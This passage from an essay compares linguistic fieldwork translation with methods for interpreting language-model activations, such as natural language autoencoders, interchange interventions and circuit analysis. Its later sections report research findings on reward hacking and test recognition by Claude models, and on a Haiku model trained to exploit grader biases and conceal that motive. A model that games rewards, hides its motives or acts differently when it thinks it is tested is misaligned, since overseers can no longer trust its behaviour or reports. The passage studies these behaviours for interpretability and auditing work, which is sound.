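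Jha and colleagues tested each translation by finding the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the second model. Across the 20 combinations of five models, that vector belonged to the right text in 82% to 100% of cases. Six of those combinations are poor evidence, because the vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. For the other 14, matching without translation failed completely, but the trained network still got at least 82% right. Gromov-Wasserstein matching also failed on these, usually ranking the right text little better than chance, so a single best match may be very hard to find even if it exists.

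Training the network was also unreliable, so Jha and colleagues trained it several times for each pair of models and kept the best result. The translations worked less well on medical records, which were unlike the search questions and encyclopedia answers in the training data, and accuracy fell to 1% for one pair.

These results show that models trained on similar text can arrive at similar arrangements of meanings, but not that people share the arrangement. Researchers don't have a million human vectors to test, only judgments about a few thousand items whose labels they already know.

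### When two minds' categories have to correspond

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, John Wentworth and David Lorell ask why categories should match at all. They describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who each sort what they observe into groups, and give three conditions under which the groups must correspond.

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about new things.
- Once someone knows a thing's group, its features tell them nothing more about one another.
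- Someone can still work out the group with confidence after ignoring any one feature.

For example, if a bird's song, beak and feathers each help identify it as a robin, Alice can miss the song and Bob can miss the beak, and they will still put the bird in the same group.

They tried this on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, running the same grouping program twice from different starting points. Leaving out one measurement lost between 0.004 and 0.177 bits of information about a flower's group. From these losses, they calculated that someone who knew a flower's group in one run should need at most 0.37 more bits to find its group in the other run in one direction, and 0.44 in the other direction. The actual figure was 0.22 bits, compared with about 1.57 for someone who knew nothing about the flower.

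The test was easy because both runs used the same program and the same flowers. The second condition held automatically, since the program assumes that features within a group are independent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they can't yet handle agents whose predictions agree only approximately, and that Alice and Bob need to share a set of features before they can compare groups. They also think most everyday words need something richer than groups.

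Still, the third condition suggests where to expect disagreement. People can ignore many of a robin's features and still recognise it, but a colour chip has little besides its hue and brightness, and nobody can tell whether a chip is green or blue while ignoring its hue. The proposal therefore gives no reason to expect every language to draw the boundary between green and blue in the same place. If it is right, a model's categories should match people's more reliably for kinds of animal than for shades of colour. The first condition is harder for a language model to meet, because a model trained on text learns to predict words, while people also predict what they will see and feel.

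## Translating and translating back

Comparing categories takes dozens of items and many speakers. Asking a consultant what a sentence means is much quicker, but even someone who speaks both languages well can give a misleading translation. *Folk definitions in linguistic fieldwork* (Dingemanse 2015) describes a fieldworker who took a remark to mean "they have already arrived". He stopped recording, packed up his equipment and rushed to the waterfront, but found nobody there. The remark meant that they had started moving in his direction.

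He found out within the hour, but a wrong gloss in a dictionary can last much longer. Hellwig (2012), in *Lexicalization of property concepts*, gives an example from Goemai, a language of central Nigeria with about 200,000 speakers. The verb *b'áng* means "become red", but a linguist would naturally gloss it as "be red", because speakers often translate sentences containing it as "the water is red". Hellwig showed speakers two video clips. In one, hibiscus turns some water red, and speakers described the result with the bare verb. In the other, the water is red from the start, and speakers used a longer form, *gòe-b'áng*, "a red one". They all agreed that the bare verb would be wrong for the second clip.

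The speakers' translation left out the change and gave only its result. This was a sensible inference, since water that has become red is now red. Hellwig's collection of recorded texts couldn't settle the question, because a text rarely shows what the speaker was looking at.

Hellwig's *Meaning and translation in linguistic fieldwork* (2010) describes how the meanings of translations influenced the analysis of such words across West Chadic, the group of languages that includes Goemai. Some linguists had classified the words as adjectives or nouns, apparently because their English and Hausa equivalents are adjectives or nouns. In Angas, a related language, a word usually glossed as "big" appears in a sentence that a 1915 source translates as "The moon is waxing", which makes sense if the word means "become big". Hellwig relied on other people's data for Angas and acknowledges that the new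 analysis may be wrong.

### One suffix for "can" and "should"

*Modals Without Scales* (Deal 2011) describes a case where two different translations both seem right. In Nez Perce, a language of the Columbia River plateau with about 30 speakers at the time, the suffix *o'qa* translates as "can" in some sentences and "should" in others. When a speaker hands two blankets to a friend who is going camping, the same sentence translates as either "You can take these two blankets" or "You should take these two blankets", and consultants said that the two "mean the same thing".

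A linguist might conclude that *o'qa* has two senses. Deal tested this by putting the suffix in other kinds of sentence.

| Sentence with *o'qa* | As "can" or "could" | As "should" or "have to" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are throwing away a lot of food that they … eat | accepted | accepted |
| They are throwing away all the food that they … eat | accepted | rejected |
| If I … go in, I will | accepted | rejected |
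| "not" with "you … go" | accepted, as "you can't go" | rejected, as "you don't have to go" |

The pattern is expected if *o'qa* always means "can". Anything people should eat is also something they could eat, so if they throw away a lot of food they should eat, they also throw away a lot of food they could eat. The inference fails with "all", because people who throw out all the healthy food and keep the crisps have thrown out everything they should eat but not everything they could eat.

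An English speaker who says "you can take these" suggests that "should" would be too strong, because the speaker could have said "should" and didn't. Nez Perce has no stronger counterpart to *o'qa*, so using it carries no such suggestion, and speakers can use it where English requires "should". The translations in the first row of the table are good, but they hide this difference between the two languages.

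Consultants found other ways to translate "have to" into Nez Perce. For "You don't have to remember it", one said something like "I'm not making you remember it". For "If I have to call the doctor, I will", one said "If you're really sick, then I will call him". These translations are sensible, but a linguist who took them as exact would wrongly conclude from the second that the Nez Perce phrase for "be really sick" means "have to".

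Deal's later paper *Reasoning about equivalence in semantic fieldwork* (2015) discusses two assumptions behind such conclusions. The first is that a sentence and its translation have the same meaning. The second is that, in a given context, speakers of any language will accept sentences that express the same range of meanings. Deal finds both useful but warns against always relying on them, because languages differ in what they make it possible or practical to express. *O'qa* is an exception to the first assumption whenever it translates "should". It is also an exception to the second, because Nez Perce speakers accept a sentence meaning "we can go home before dark" when they have to go, while an English speaker would find that too weak.

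### The trip back

A common check is back-translation. One person translates a sentence into another language, a second person translates the result back without seeing the original, and the researcher compares the back-translation with the original. If the two differ in meaning, at least one of the translations changed it.

The researcher learns less when the back-translation matches the original. Deal asked consultants to translate "To speak well, you have to know a lot of words" into Nez Perce and then to translate their own sentence back. Two consultants used the suffix *o'qa* for "have to", and both came back with "you need to know a lot of words", even though the suffix means "can". They had heard the original, and most people could guess what advice a sentence about speaking well is likely to give.

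Using a second translator who hasn't heard the original removes one of these problems, but it doesn't help if the two translators share a mistake. Suppose two of Cook's sailors had learned Guugu Yimithirr from the same list, which gave *meanang* for "fire". One writes a note asking for *meanang*, and the other reads it and brings a burning stick. They could exchange notes for years without a misunderstanding, even though a Guugu Yimithirr speaker might take the word to mean "meat".

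### A model that writes descriptions and a model that reads them

Researchers at Anthropic have built a system that back-translates the internal states of a language model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two altered copies of the model they want to understand. It works like this:

1. The original model reads some text. The researchers record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
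2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, reads a fixed request to describe a vector. The activation h stands in the request where the vector for a word would normally be. The verbalizer writes an explanation z, which consists of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z but never sees h. A final learned step multiplies its last activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, which gives the reconstruction R(z).

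Training makes the average error small:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by adjusting its output towards h. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by making explanations that lead to smaller errors more likely.

To report how well this works, the researchers compare the error with that of a system that ignores its input and always guesses the average activation h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

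A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nothing in L requires the explanation to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read a text and guess what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops. They then train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. The warm start alone gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.

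A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned. If p₀(w) is the probability it gave to the next token w after the warm start, and p(w) is the probability it gives now, the penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL = Σ p(w) · log [p(w) / p₀(w)]

which is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The writing still gets worse during training, but it stays readable.

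### A swapped dictionary

The two copies can make the same mistake as Cook's sailors. Suppose a model has only two internal states, (1, 0) when it is about to write "rabbit" and (0, 1) when it is about to write "mouse". The verbalizer describes each state in one word. Either copy may use the two words with their ordinary meanings or with the meanings swapped.

| Verbalizer | Reconstructor | Word for the rabbit state (1, 0) | Rebuilt state | Squared error |
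| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | ordinary | rabbit | (1, 0) | 0 |
| swapped | swapped | mouse | (1, 0) | 0 |
| swapped | ordinary | mouse | (0, 1) | 2 |
| ordinary | swapped | rabbit | (0, 1) | 2 |

The same errors occur for the mouse state. When both copies have the words swapped, the reconstruction is perfect and the fraction of variance explained is 1, even though every description is wrong.

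Further training would not fix this. If the verbalizer started writing "rabbit" for the rabbit state one time in ten, the average error for that state would rise from 0 to 0.2, and training would push the verbalizer back to its old word. The two copies would have to change together. The warm start matters so much because the dictionary they end up with depends heavily on where they start.

This swap is easy to detect from outside, unlike the remappings of a whole language that Quine's argument relies on. The model would write "rabbit" just after the verbalizer had written "mouse". A researcher could also expose the swap by changing "mouse" to "rabbit" and giving the new word to the swapped reconstructor. The reconstructor would return (0, 1), and putting that state into the model would make it write "mouse".

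### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an edit of this kind with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two results. They then changed the model's activation at the line break to

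h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. Other completions were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This rules out the swapped dictionary for these words. The reconstructor turned the edited text containing "mouse" into a state that makes the model write "mouse", so it uses the word normally. The verbalizer must do the same for the two copies to reconstruct well.

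The edit is weaker evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might produce the word even if the model had no plan. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

A second edit avoids putting the answer in the text. A user asks for an odd number, but the instructions contain a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gives an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. However, the model's behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through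 Anthropic's public service.

The most convincing check came from the training data rather than from editing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They found a similar pattern for Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

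They also tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they don't depend much on the exact words. But this test would miss a swapped dictionary, because a French translation will preserve the error if the reconstructor treats *souris* the same way as "mouse".

Many claims in the explanations are false. In the couplet example, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show which particular claims are false. The proportion of false claims stayed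 about the same throughout training.

### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. They used Anthropic's published code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model, and changed only the guesses Claude wrote.

First, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but stopped completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. They also had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. Only 9% of the explanations still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and praise for Carthage used up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

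False descriptions can help it do that. In the next test, the researchers told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

| Warm start | Plausible claims, before and after reinforcement learning | Variance explained, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
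| Claude's best guesses | 21% → 7.6% | 0.61 → 0.70 |
| Claude's false descriptions | 0.08% → 0.7% | 0.33 → 0.68 |

The two systems ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one made plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning barely corrected the false descriptions and made the good ones worse.

The scores come from Claude Opus 4.8, which split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and rated each from 0 to 1. It gave partial credit generously and skipped claims it couldn't check. It compared the claims with the text because nobody knows what the activation actually contains. If Qwen's activation encoded a mistake about the text and the verbalizer described that mistake correctly, the claim would still have counted as implausible. Such cases can hardly explain a rate as low as 7.6%, but they are why the researchers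 call claims "plausible" rather than "true".

The researchers suggest two reasons why such bad descriptions work so well. The first is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and the last word seems to matter most. A system that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67. The second is that the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese origins for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn that "Portuguese" indicates Latin America, which is a looser version of the swapped dictionary.

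Anthropic's larger system does better. The same researchers report that, for Opus 4.6, about 64% of its claims about themes are plausible, along with 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. Yet it explains only 0.61 of the variance, less than either system in the table. The drop from 21% to 7.6% may therefore be specific to small models or to this training data, which was a fifth of what Anthropic used for the same model. But both sets of results show that a good reconstruction score is no reason to believe an explanation.

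### Finding a state and explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this problem goes beyond factual errors. They imagine a two-part explanation. The first part is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the state. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

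The deletion test doesn't answer this, because the researchers deleted only claims about the text the model had read, and none about what the model was doing with it. In reply to the rabbit example, Šekrst and Geld accept that changing a word can move the reconstruction to a different state, but point out that the score didn't show what that state does. The researchers learned what it does by changing the model's activation and seeing what the model wrote.

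This objection is right about the score but weaker against the conclusions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw. As Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, they treated explanations as hypotheses and checked each main case in another way. In one case, a calculator tool was rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, gave the same result.

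The disagreement matters most where no direct check exists. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations suggest Claude recognises a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations. Claude rarely mentions such a suspicion in its own text. Nobody can look up what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect the belief. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic generally lowered this measure of recognition. As expected, the measure rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those it has when a prompt states that it is being tested, and fell when they pushed them away.

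Šekrst and Geld argue that these results show that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. It might respond to artificial wording or to the format of a benchmark. The last experiment counts somewhat against format alone, because the researchers found the direction by comparing a prompt about testing with a similar one that didn't mention it. But it doesn't rule out another gloss, that the state represents the topic of testing. Only two of 50 ordinary programming sessions set off the measure, and in both people were discussing how to design tests. Researchers could find out whether the state represents being tested or the topic of testing by comparing more conversations like these with realistic tests that never mention testing.

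Sometimes researchers know the answer because they planted it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Automated investigators without access to its training data discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts when they could read the explanations, and in under 3% when they had only other tools. The explanations evidently contain useful information, but most investigations still failed. Šekrst and Geld point out that a model in ordinary use has no planted answer to compare the explanations with.

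They suggest a practical check based on the rabbit edit. A researcher would change only the part of an explanation that describes what a state does, then see how much the reconstruction changes. If it hardly changes, the score is not evidence for that part. If it does change, the researcher can use the difference to edit the model's activation and test whether the model behaves as the new text predicts.

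### Messages that lead a listener to the same beliefs

An older standard for translating between machines and people uses an ordinary listener in place of the autoencoder's trained reconstructor. Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed it in *Translating Neuralese* (2017) for programs that learn to play a game together by sending each other vectors, for which no dictionary exists. They count a vector and an English sentence as having the same meaning if both would give a listener the same beliefs about the situation. They infer those beliefs from the situations in which the programs send the vector and those in which people say the sentence. The best translation is the sentence with the smallest average KL divergence between the two sets of beliefs.

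Suppose a listener has to guess which of three colours the sender is looking at. The numbers here are invented.

| Message | Red | Orange | Blue | Divergence from the vector, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the vector | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "red" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| "a warm colour" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| "blue" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 4.14 |

The best translation is "a warm colour". The colour is by far most likely to be red, but the word "red" would make an English listener too sure of that.

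A swapped dictionary fails this test because the person who receives the translation took no part in the training that made the two translators agree. A Guugu Yimithirr speaker given the sailor's note expects someone who wants meat, and an English reader given the word "mouse" expects a mouse when the model is about to write "rabbit".

The method needs a list of possible situations, which is easy to draw up for three colours and much harder for an activation inside a large model. For the claim that a model is deciding to soften bad news, the list would have to include what the model writes without that state. A reader of the explanation would expect the model to write bad news more bluntly in that case, and researchers can remove the state to check.

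## Changing internal states to test a gloss

A linguist can change the sentence, the scene or the question, but can't directly replace a consultant's thought of a kangaroo with the thought of a fish while the consultant is responding. Researchers can do something very similar with a language model. If an internal state means X, replacing it with the state for Y should change the output as a change from X to Y would.

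The usual form of this test is the interchange intervention. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines it using two prompts. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt s and records the value a(s) of some part a of its internal state. The researcher then runs the model on a base prompt b, replacing the value of a with a(s) and letting everything else run as usual. The resulting output is M(b; a ← a(s)).

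To predict that output, the researcher needs a hypothesis about the steps by which the model reaches its answer. Suppose the hypothesis is that a stands for a variable V in those steps. Let A(b; V ← V(s)) be the answer the steps give for b when V has the value it would have for s. The gloss passes on this pair of prompts if

M(b; a ← a(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s))

The proportion of pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

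For example, the base might be "The year after 2023 is" and the source "The year after 2000 is". If a stands for the year, the model should now write 2001. If it still writes 2024, a doesn't carry the year in a way the model uses. The model has to answer the unaltered prompts correctly, or a failure could just mean it can't do the task.

These two prompts alone can't rule out that a stands for the answer, 2001, rather than the year. A base prompt that asks a different question distinguishes between the two glosses.

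| Gloss of the state taken from "The year after 2000 is" | Output for "The year after 2023 is" | Output for "The year before 2023 is" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the year 2000 | 2001 | 1999 |
| the answer is 2001 | 2001 | 2001 |

Researchers can also change a few features instead of a whole activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction, because that also throws away whatever the dictionary failed to capture, and the output might change for that reason alone. The safer edit adds only the difference:

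h′ = h + Σ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) · dᵢ

Here h is the original activation, and each fᵢ is the strength of a feature before the edit and f′ᵢ its strength afterwards.

### From Austin to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

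They used a dictionary of 30 million features, traced which ones contributed to the answer and sorted these into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They did the same for a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a "California" group where "Texas" had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento".

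If the model had only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the "Texas" features with another state's should have made no difference. The swap doesn't rule out that the "Texas" features mean "the answer is Austin", but other edits help rule it out. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "capital" features, the features that promote "Austin" weakened, while the "Texas" features stayed largely unchanged. If the "Texas" features meant "the answer is Austin", they should have weakened too. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it write something other than a capital.

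Some effects of one feature on another follow automatically from how the researchers made the edits, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also chose the groups and labels before measuring any effects, so they could not relabel a group to suit the result.

This test was looser than a strict interchange, which inserts the source value unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues pushed the Texas features to a negative multiple of their normal strength and chose how strongly to activate the replacements. Places that were not US states needed a stronger push. The strength of the push raises the same doubt here as in the edit that made Claude rhyme on "mouse". The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin in addition to the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so most answers may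 not have intermediate steps this easy to label.

### The same word in another language

The researchers in the Dallas example had to find the right features before they could swap them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead looked for parts of a model that carry a word's meaning, whatever the word is. They examined attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these, called induction heads, help a model repeat text it has already read.

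A model reads "waxwing" as three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time should help to predict only the next token. One that copies the whole word should also help with the token after that. To find such heads, Feucht and colleagues gave a model a string of random tokens followed by a word, then the same random string and the word's first token. In a second version, they replaced the first half of the prompt with other tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They then took a head's output from the first version, at the token just before the word began its second appearance, and put it into the second version. The head's score is

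average over words of [ P(c₂ with the head's output replaced) − P(c₂ without) ]

where c₂ is the word's second token, such as "ax".

They scored every head of four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 names and terms. In Llama-2-7b, an old open model from Meta, the best head raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next best head. No single head carries much of the information about a word, so the researchers had to replace many heads together.

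In the main test, the source prompt contained five Spanish words with their Italian translations, followed by a request for the Italian for "child". The base prompt was a request to translate a word, such as the one for "lemon", from Japanese to Chinese. The model's output after the swap depends on what information the heads carry.

| What the heads carry | Expected output |
| --- | --- |
| the Italian word for "child" | "child" in Italian |
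| the meaning "child" | "child" in Chinese |
| the choice of Italian | "lemon" in Italian |

Llama-2-7b wrote "child" in Chinese. The swap worked best with about 80 heads.

Another set of heads, which help a model recognise the task from a list of examples, had the opposite effect. Putting these from a French–English prompt into 128 German–Russian prompts made the model write the original word in English. But the same swap failed to produce Italian with the Spanish–Italian and Japanese–Chinese prompts. Changing the meaning also worked least well for the languages where changing the output language worked best, so the two sets of heads are not equally separate across languages.

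Removing heads had similar results. Without the heads that copy whole words, models got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could generally still copy nonsense. Without 32 of the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines".

These results rule out spelling as a gloss for what the 80 heads carry. They are better evidence of meaning than an activation can give, since Karne's features in Gemma often stopped activating when the same Serbian sentence was written in a different alphabet. But the test doesn't show precisely which meaning the heads carry, because Feucht and colleagues accepted any of several listed translations, and nobody checked whether the heads separate "child" from "son" or "teenager".

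### When a good label predicts no effect

A label can accurately describe what activates a state and still be no help in predicting what changing the state will do. Huang and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In a sample of 300 neurons from the best-scoring 0.6%, only 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only half of those that activated a neuron fitted its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

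They then tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's answers, using tasks such as naming a country's capital, converting miles to kilometres and putting a verb in the past tense. For each task, they selected the neurons whose labels named the relevant concept and swapped their values between prompts. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping neurons whose activation followed the concept in the test prompts changed the answers much more often. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

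So the poor labels were part of the problem, but even well-chosen neurons had an effect only when hundreds were changed together. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer. If many neurons carry the same information, the rest still produce the original answer after one is replaced.

A label can also correctly describe what activates a state but not what the state does, either because later layers ignore the information or because the state has a different function. One neuron might detect a number and another might compare two numbers, and both could be labelled "numerical values". Researchers have since begun to write separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it contributes to the output. The feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" needed both descriptions because it was active in contexts that fit the label but had incoherent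 effects.

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour shouldn't assume that the feature with the right label is the best thing to change. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark of methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Pushing the model along a direction computed directly from its activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

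### A swap that works by an unused route

A swap can also succeed when the gloss is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. The case is easiest to see in a made-up model whose state is three numbers, p, q and r. The model writes "Austin" if 2q + r is positive and "Sacramento" if it is negative.

| State | p | q | r | 2q + r | Output |
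| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prompt about Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Austin |
| prompt about California | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Sacramento |
| Texas prompt after the swap | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Sacramento |

In ordinary use, the answer depends on r. The model doesn't use p, although p differs between the two states, and q is always 0. A researcher searching for a direction that controls the answer might find the one that measures p + q, which is 1 for Texas and −1 for California. Replacing the Texas value with the California value lowers p and q by 1 each, and the model then writes "Sacramento". The swap works only because it gives q a value that q never has in ordinary use, but the researcher concludes from it that the model stores the state in this direction.

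Setting p and q to the values they take for California, −1 and 0, exposes the mistake, because the model still writes "Austin". Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing with naturally occurring values like these, making edits of the same size in other directions, and measuring effects that should not occur. A failed swap also needs careful interpretation, because if a model has two routes to the same answer, blocking one may change nothing even though the model normally uses it.

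### Would Quine accept evidence from inside?

Quine held that even all the physical facts don't settle how to translate a language. In 1974 David Lewis asked instead how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew everything about him as a physical system but nothing yet about his mind or language. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that this problem was hypothetical for people, because nobody has that knowledge of a brain, but is close to practical for AI systems. Researchers can record every number in a model and rerun it under any conditions they like.

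Philosophers have proposed that a state's content depends on what the state correlates with (information) or on what it causes (use). Activation tests give evidence of the correlations, and interventions of the effects. According to Chalmers, information-based theories work less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use-based theories often leave a state's content indeterminate, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

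Even the combination doesn't distinguish "rabbit" from "rabbit stage". If a researcher replaces a model's rabbit state with its hen state, the model will write about a hen, and anyone who prefers "rabbit stage" will say that a hen stage has replaced a rabbit stage. Finding out how the model counts rabbits might help. A mechanism that kept one record for each animal would fit "rabbit", while one that kept a record for each moment and then merged the records would fit "rabbit stage". Either finding would be a reason to prefer one gloss, and Quine's linguist never had evidence of this kind. A sceptic could still reinterpret the records.

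For small neural networks, researchers have found many explanations that pass the same test. This is comparable to producing two complete translation manuals that fit the same speaker, which Quine never did. The explanations show indeterminacy only if no further evidence could distinguish between them; otherwise, the test was too permissive.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example, a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inner layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possibility. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the neurons and connections, that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as "and" or "or",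 and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One reason for such numbers is easy to see. Suppose a neuron simply adds its two inputs.

| Inputs | Neuron's value | Read as "or" | Read as "and" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron that adds two binary inputs can be described as an "or" gate if any output above 0 counts as 1, or as an "and" gate if only 2 does. This ambiguity comes from allowing only glosses with two values. "The sum of the inputs" describes the neuron better than either. If later neurons respond differently to 1 and 2, "or" leaves out a distinction that the network uses.

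The 85 circuits also come from a permissive test. A circuit that works alone shows what part of the network could do, but the whole network may work differently. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, for example by showing that those parts have no effect on the behaviour.

Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They took two different procedures for computing "exclusive or" and looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps of each. Using interchange interventions as the test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. A network with spare capacity may contain the steps of both procedures, so some of these matches could be correct at the same time. The task also has only four possible inputs, apart from small random noise, which leaves few chances for two explanations to disagree.

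When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four tasks. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the typical number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the explanations with the fewest parts still left more than one. These are toy networks, and a language model has to handle far more varied inputs, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show that it does.

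They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works for that purpose. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended their method this way against Makelov's example. The defence works for control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a state means when nobody is editing it.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

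A variable may be spread over a whole activation instead of sitting in particular neurons. Researchers therefore often search for an alignment map φ, which rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h_b), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_s) )

Here h_b is the activation on the base prompt and h_s is the activation on the source prompt. The map is usually linear, in practice a rotation or reflection of the space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map need not be linear, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it.

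The proof assumes that every layer still contains enough information to identify the input, and that every possible answer has some activation that produces it. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can itself identify the prompts that the mixed coordinates came from, look up the answer the algorithm would give, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer.

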